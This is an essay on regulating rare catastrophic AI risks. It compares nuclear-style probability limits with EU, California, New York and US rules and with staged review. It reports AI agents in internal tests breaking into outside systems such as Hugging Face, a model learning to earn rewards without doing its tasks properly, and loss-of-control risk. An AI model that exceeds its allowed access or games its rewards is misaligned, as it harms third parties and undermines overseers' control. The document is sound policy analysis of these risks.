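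A developer can make a much stronger case for a weak model. If a model cannot give useful help with any step in making a pathogen, attackers gain nothing from it, and the developer does not have to estimate how many attackers there are. This resembles showing that a reactor accident is physically impossible. The case depends on thorough tests, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have. A developer can no longer make this case once a model performs well in tests.

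### Should developers have to meet a numerical limit?

Some people want AI developers to show that the risk from their systems is below a stated annual figure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, has argued for quantitative safety requirements comparable to those for nuclear plants. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives several reasons for such limits. A limit stated in deaths or dollars applies to the harm itself, and the same limit can cover both cyberattacks and pathogens. It leaves developers free to choose their safety measures. If the regulator sets it in advance, a company cannot estimate its risk first and then decide that the result is acceptable.

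When critics object that nobody can calculate the risk, supporters of a cut-off can reply that the applicant bears the burden of proof. A company that cannot show its reactor is safe does not get a licence, however hard the calculation is. On this view, if testing cannot show that a powerful AI system is safe enough, the developer should wait until some other method can.

This position is consistent, but a strict limit would then amount to a ban on capable systems, and supporters should defend it as a ban and accept the loss of whatever good those systems would do. Developers, however, would be more likely to produce an estimate that meets the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists this incentive among the main objections. Zamalloa-Chion wants society to tolerate far less risk of human extinction than of a skyscraper collapsing, but opposes "regulation asking for fake low probabilities".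 The Utah applicant's claim that pilots would steer away from the casks suggests how a developer might arrive at such an estimate.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using the figures mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. The regulator or company would choose a tolerable risk, model the paths to harm, and then work out how capable an AI system could become before the risk exceeded the limit. Suppose the limit for one kind of attack is one in 10,000 a year, 20 groups attempt it each year, and each now has a one in a million chance of success. The present risk is 2 in 100,000 a year, so an AI system could raise each group's chance fivefold, to one in 200,000, before the total reached the limit. The capability threshold would be the level of skill at which a system gives that much help.

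The main argument for this approach is that evaluators can test a model's abilities today but cannot observe how often a catastrophe would happen. The approach would also improve on company practice in 2024. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm and paid little attention to how likely the harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold stricter than necessary.

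The weakness is that an error in the risk model leads to an error in the threshold. If 100 groups were trying instead of 20, the present risk would already be at the limit and the AI model could not safely give any help. Once the threshold is in force, people may also forget that it depends on a guess about the number of groups. The regulator should therefore publish the guess with the threshold and revise both when new evidence arrives.

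A third group thinks that any such number would be false precision. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, think that anyone who puts a probability on a catastrophic pandemic, a nuclear war or "our subjection to robots" is misleading people. They follow John Maynard Keynes, who held that there is no scientific basis for calculating the probability of some future events. Their case is stronger for AI than for reactors, because a figure of one in a million for a reactor rests at least partly on counted failures of pumps and valves. The same figure for an AI system would seem equally authoritative without having such data behind it.

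Phillips-Robins rejects this position, drawing on Milton Friedman's argument that people act as if they assigned probabilities even when they decline to state them. Someone who says that nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway, and then takes the subway, has treated the chance as small. A regulator that lets a company release a model has likewise treated the chance of a catastrophe as small, and writing down the probability at least lets others challenge it.

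Friedman's argument is an answer to people who would give up on estimates altogether, but it is a poor defence of a pass-or-fail line, because a regulator may need some probability in order to decide and still lack the evidence to tell 0.9 in a million from 50 in a million. Phillips-Robins would have agencies give a full qualitative justification alongside their numbers when the probabilities are very low and uncertain. Murray and colleagues make a similarly limited claim for their own figures, that exact numbers let experts find where they disagree.

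Zamalloa-Chion's alternative is the British rule that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. In its usual form, a company must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics call the rule vague and say it can discourage innovation. The rule suits the available evidence better than a cut-off does, because a developer can often measure whether a safeguard halves the rate of harmful replies without knowing how often a harmful reply leads to a catastrophe. But a regulator could not use it to decide whether the risk that remains after every practicable safeguard is low enough to allow release.

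## Would staged review work for AI systems?

If nobody can show that a catastrophic AI failure is rare enough to ignore, a regulator could still let a developer proceed in steps and reassess the risk as evidence arrives. Parts of such a system already exist. Governments and companies have rules for choosing which models and dangers to review closely, but none of the main rules uses a fixed annual frequency as a cut-off.

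### What the rules use instead of a frequency

The European Union's AI Act starts with the computing power used to train a model. The threshold for "systemic risk" is 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. California's threshold is ten times higher. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it includes operations used for later modifications as well as the original training, and the law classes developers with annual revenue above $500 million as "large".

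Both figures are like the NRC staff's airport test in the Private Fuel Storage case, which was easy to apply and only picked out what needed a fuller study. They don't measure how likely a model is to do harm. Counting modifications stops a developer from staying below the threshold by dividing up the work. For example, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and modified with another 3 × 10^25 is over California's threshold. But a developer that finds a more efficient training method can build an equally capable model with less computing and stay below the threshold.

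The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the harm must come from a single incident of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon.

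This reverses the Darlington cut-off, because California put numbers on the harm but described the probability only as "material". One developer might consider a 1 per cent chance material, and another might draw the line at one in a million. The single-incident rule also allows a kind of splitting, because ten attacks that each injured 40 people would injure 400 in total, but none of them would count.

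In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. "Unreasonable" suits a release decision better than "material" because it lets the tolerable probability fall as the harm rises, as in negligence law.

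Much of the screening happens inside companies. California requires large developers to publish a framework, and *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that each developer uses it to define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in a comparison with the EU's code of practice. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a coming model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. Probability enters a capability threshold only through the prior judgment that a model with that ability would be too dangerous without more safeguards.

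The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary, and companies can follow it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For any model covered by its safety chapter, a developer has to analyse four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The developer therefore can't dismiss any of these as improbable before studying it.

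For each danger, the developer estimates the probability and severity of harm, in figures or in words. One of the code's examples of an acceptable estimate is "unlikely", which could mean one in ten or one in a million. The developer then compares the model with risk tiers, which it defines mainly by measurable abilities, and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable with a safety margin. In setting the margin, it has to consider how accurate similar assessments have been, whether the tests revealed everything the model can do, and whether the safeguards might fail. Most of the nuclear cut-offs lack such an explicit allowance for errors in the assessment. But the developer itself chooses the tiers and the margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

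| Rule | What brings a model or danger under review | How probability enters |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations in training | Not in the threshold, though the Act defines risk by probability and severity |
| EU code | Four named dangers, plus others the developer identifies | The developer estimates it, in figures or words |
| California | More than 10^26 operations, and a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | The risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
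| New York, as first passed | A risk of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage | The risk must be "unreasonable" |
| Company frameworks | An ability that the company has defined as dangerous | Through the judgment behind the threshold |

### The lighter route

Under the code, a developer can skip some of the work, including tests by independent outsiders, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and know of no other difference that would raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

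This is a sensible use of risk calculations, which are more reliable for comparisons than for absolute totals. It mainly helps developers whose models trail the leading ones, because a record-setting model will fail the benchmark condition.

The rules for choosing a reference model are weaker. A model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can qualify if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. But a year or two without a disaster is poor evidence about the risk of rare ones. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped, which is slow for an industry that replaces its models every few months.

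### Where review can happen

Before training there is no model to test, but a reviewer can check whether the company is ready to handle what it expects to build. Under the code, developers should also forecast when they will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. Anthropic imposed a hold point of this kind on itself in late 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory.

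Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when training begins. The objection is fair because Anthropic set the condition and will also decide whether it has met it, though the security work may well have been valuable.

During training, developers can test unfinished versions and undo faulty work more easily than a nuclear builder can undo a faulty foundation. The code requires quick checks at trigger points, which a developer can define by time, computing used or stage of development. Checking during training can work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training in February 2026 after it saw signs that a model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month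 and flagged over 10 per cent of them for faults.

The next stage is internal use, when a company's own staff use a finished model. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A developer that started using a model just after sending a quarterly summary could use it for nearly three months before telling the state. The state also doesn't approve or reject internal use based on these summaries.

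Internal use of a model matters most when the work is building the next one. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model (one that advances on the most capable so far) for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei, who wants to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can supervise, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is enough for some tests, but the EU code gives 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Safety and security work is exempt, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

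Before release, a developer that follows the code completes a full assessment and sends a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer continues to monitor the model afterwards and repeats the assessment when circumstances change enough. New tools or more computing time per answer can trigger a repeat, because both can make a model more dangerous even if its weights stay the same.

### Thirty days in Washington

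The United States has something close to a staged licence, although the order that created it disclaims licensing. The executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully demand a permit without statutory authority, and the order invoked none.

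Ten days later the government used a different power. Lawfare reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the restriction on foreigners' use of one of them "chaotic". According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. The company did not think this should become the long-term default.

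The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished the "voluntary" framework in early August but declined to publish it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* had already described a pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

These events show that officials can stop or reverse a release. But as long as the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell which catastrophes the officials consider, how probable a catastrophe has to be to count, or what they have left for later. Allowing more than 30 days would not fix that. More time would not have helped at the Macondo well either, because nobody was required to consider a very large blowout.

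### Does the hazard wait for the licence?

A reactor without fuel cannot melt down, but AI models have already caused harm before anyone released them.

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use. A review required only before release might never have covered that model.

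Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to company figures quoted by Willison (2026), the incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, and the earliest happened in April, three months before anyone noticed. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident that occurred in its own tests of an Anthropic model.

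The behaviour appeared in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run had been equally likely to show it, an outside reviewer who watched 500 runs would have had only a 2 per cent chance of seeing it. But four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so a reviewer who picked the right test might have had a much better chance.

Tests can be riskier than ordinary use because evaluators often need to remove safeguards to learn what a model can do. Anthropic ran those tests without the protections against misuse that it adds for general release, and the EU code requires developers to give independent evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. An AI agent reaches the equivalent of loading fuel when a capable model can first act on a computer, which may be months before release.

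None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and they are weak evidence of how likely one is, but they show that the hazard can arrive before the review. Both companies reacted quickly once they knew. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began its review, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety.

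### The research exemption

European officials now have to decide whether their law covers such tests. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The exclusion lets scientists experiment without involving a regulator, but its drafters are unlikely to have foreseen a test that reached another company's systems.

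Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission confirmed only that it was studying the companies' answers to its questions. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

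Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told the outlet that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official thought this had happened with Hugging Face.

This reading exempts ordinary research but still covers companies whose tests go wrong. Its weakness is that the developer's duties would begin only after the model had escaped, when precautions are too late, and nobody could tell during a test whether the law applied to it. A nuclear regulator with the same powers could act only after radioactivity had left the site.

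Both companies have signed the EU code, which covers development before release, so the Commission can compare their conduct with a written standard. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, so the dispute may end up in court. Legislators could settle it more clearly by keeping the exemption only for models that cannot reach outside systems or do serious harm, and requiring a containment review before any other model is tested.

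### What a limited release can show

Staging still makes sense for many failures. The EU code lists several forms, such as giving access only to vetted users at first, widening access as monitoring results come in, and withholding the model's weights.

Most testing before release is far too small to find a failure that happens once in 250 million messages. If a company sent 1 per cent of ChatGPT's reported 2.5 billion daily messages to a new model for 30 days, the model would answer 750 million messages. By the rule of three, such a failure would then have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. The expected number of failures would be three, compared with 300 if the company had switched all its users at once.

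The calculation assumes that somebody recognises the failure when it happens and that the early users resemble the later ones. Vetted users are likely to include few criminals, so a month without incidents among them provides little evidence about misuse. If the failure is a catastrophe, even one is unacceptable, so staging helps only by cutting the exposure during that month a hundredfold.

A company can also withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June. This makes refusing approval less expensive for a model than for a finished reactor, because the company keeps the model and can release it once the safeguards improve. The money for training has already been spent, as it has for a reactor's construction, but a delay need not waste it.

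The pressure to approve comes mainly from competition. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said on X that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. He calls even six weeks "substantial" in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rule that binds every developer in a country removes most of this disadvantage among them, but they can still fall behind developers abroad.

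### What a later stage cannot undo

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, run them and train away the safeguards. The company can stop offering the download but can't recall the copies, so a regulator who reviews the model later can't reverse the release. Theft has the same effect without the company deciding to publish. Publication should therefore be the last stage, and the regulator should settle any questions about misuse it has deferred before then.

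Other developers' published models also limit what staging can achieve. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face incident. If that happens, holding back one company's model only gives defenders time to repair their systems. That time can still be valuable, but the regulator should say how it expects people to use it.

Internal use is harder to control because it leaves no public trace. If a model helps build its successor, withdrawing the first model does not remove what it contributed to the second. A flaw could pass from one to the other in code or training data before any outside reviewer had seen either. Anthropic's 14-day wait directly addresses this risk, so the idea is worth taking seriously even though nobody outside the company can yet enforce it.

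### Leaving a rare catastrophe until later

How early a review must come depends on how the catastrophe would happen. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon needs access to the model, so a regulator can leave most of the assessment of that risk until just before outsiders get access, provided the weights are secure against theft. Loss of control can happen without release, so a regulator needs to assess that risk before the first test in which a capable model could reach real systems, and again before the model does research on its successor.

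Safe deferral would then require a written question, a deadline and somebody outside the company who can refuse. A deadline tied to an event would work better than a calendar date, because a company can move from training to internal use in days. For example, the regulator might bar the company from connecting a model to the internet, letting it write training code or publishing its weights until a named body has accepted the evidence on a named danger. That body could not simply dismiss the danger as improbable.

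In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with some of these parts, including required risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside companies. He would also block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports most of this but doubts that risk reports can be made hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for California's law while keeping another of its own, and thinks companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised. The regulator should review the document a company uses for its real decisions.

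Reporting also has to be compulsory. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, but another company might not. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports have not been enough. He wants mandatory reporting, power to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use their models internally. An incident should also reopen the approvals that relied on the model staying contained.

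A nuclear regulator that waits will see a finished design, but the probability of a rare AI catastrophe may be as uncertain after a year of limited release as before it. An AI regulator therefore has to decide at the first stage what will happen if evidence about that probability is still missing at the deadline. It could allow a step that the developer can reverse, such as adding vetted users, under close monitoring if one failure during that step would be survivable. It should not allow the developer to publish the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, or to let the model build a successor without close supervision, until the developer has that evidence.
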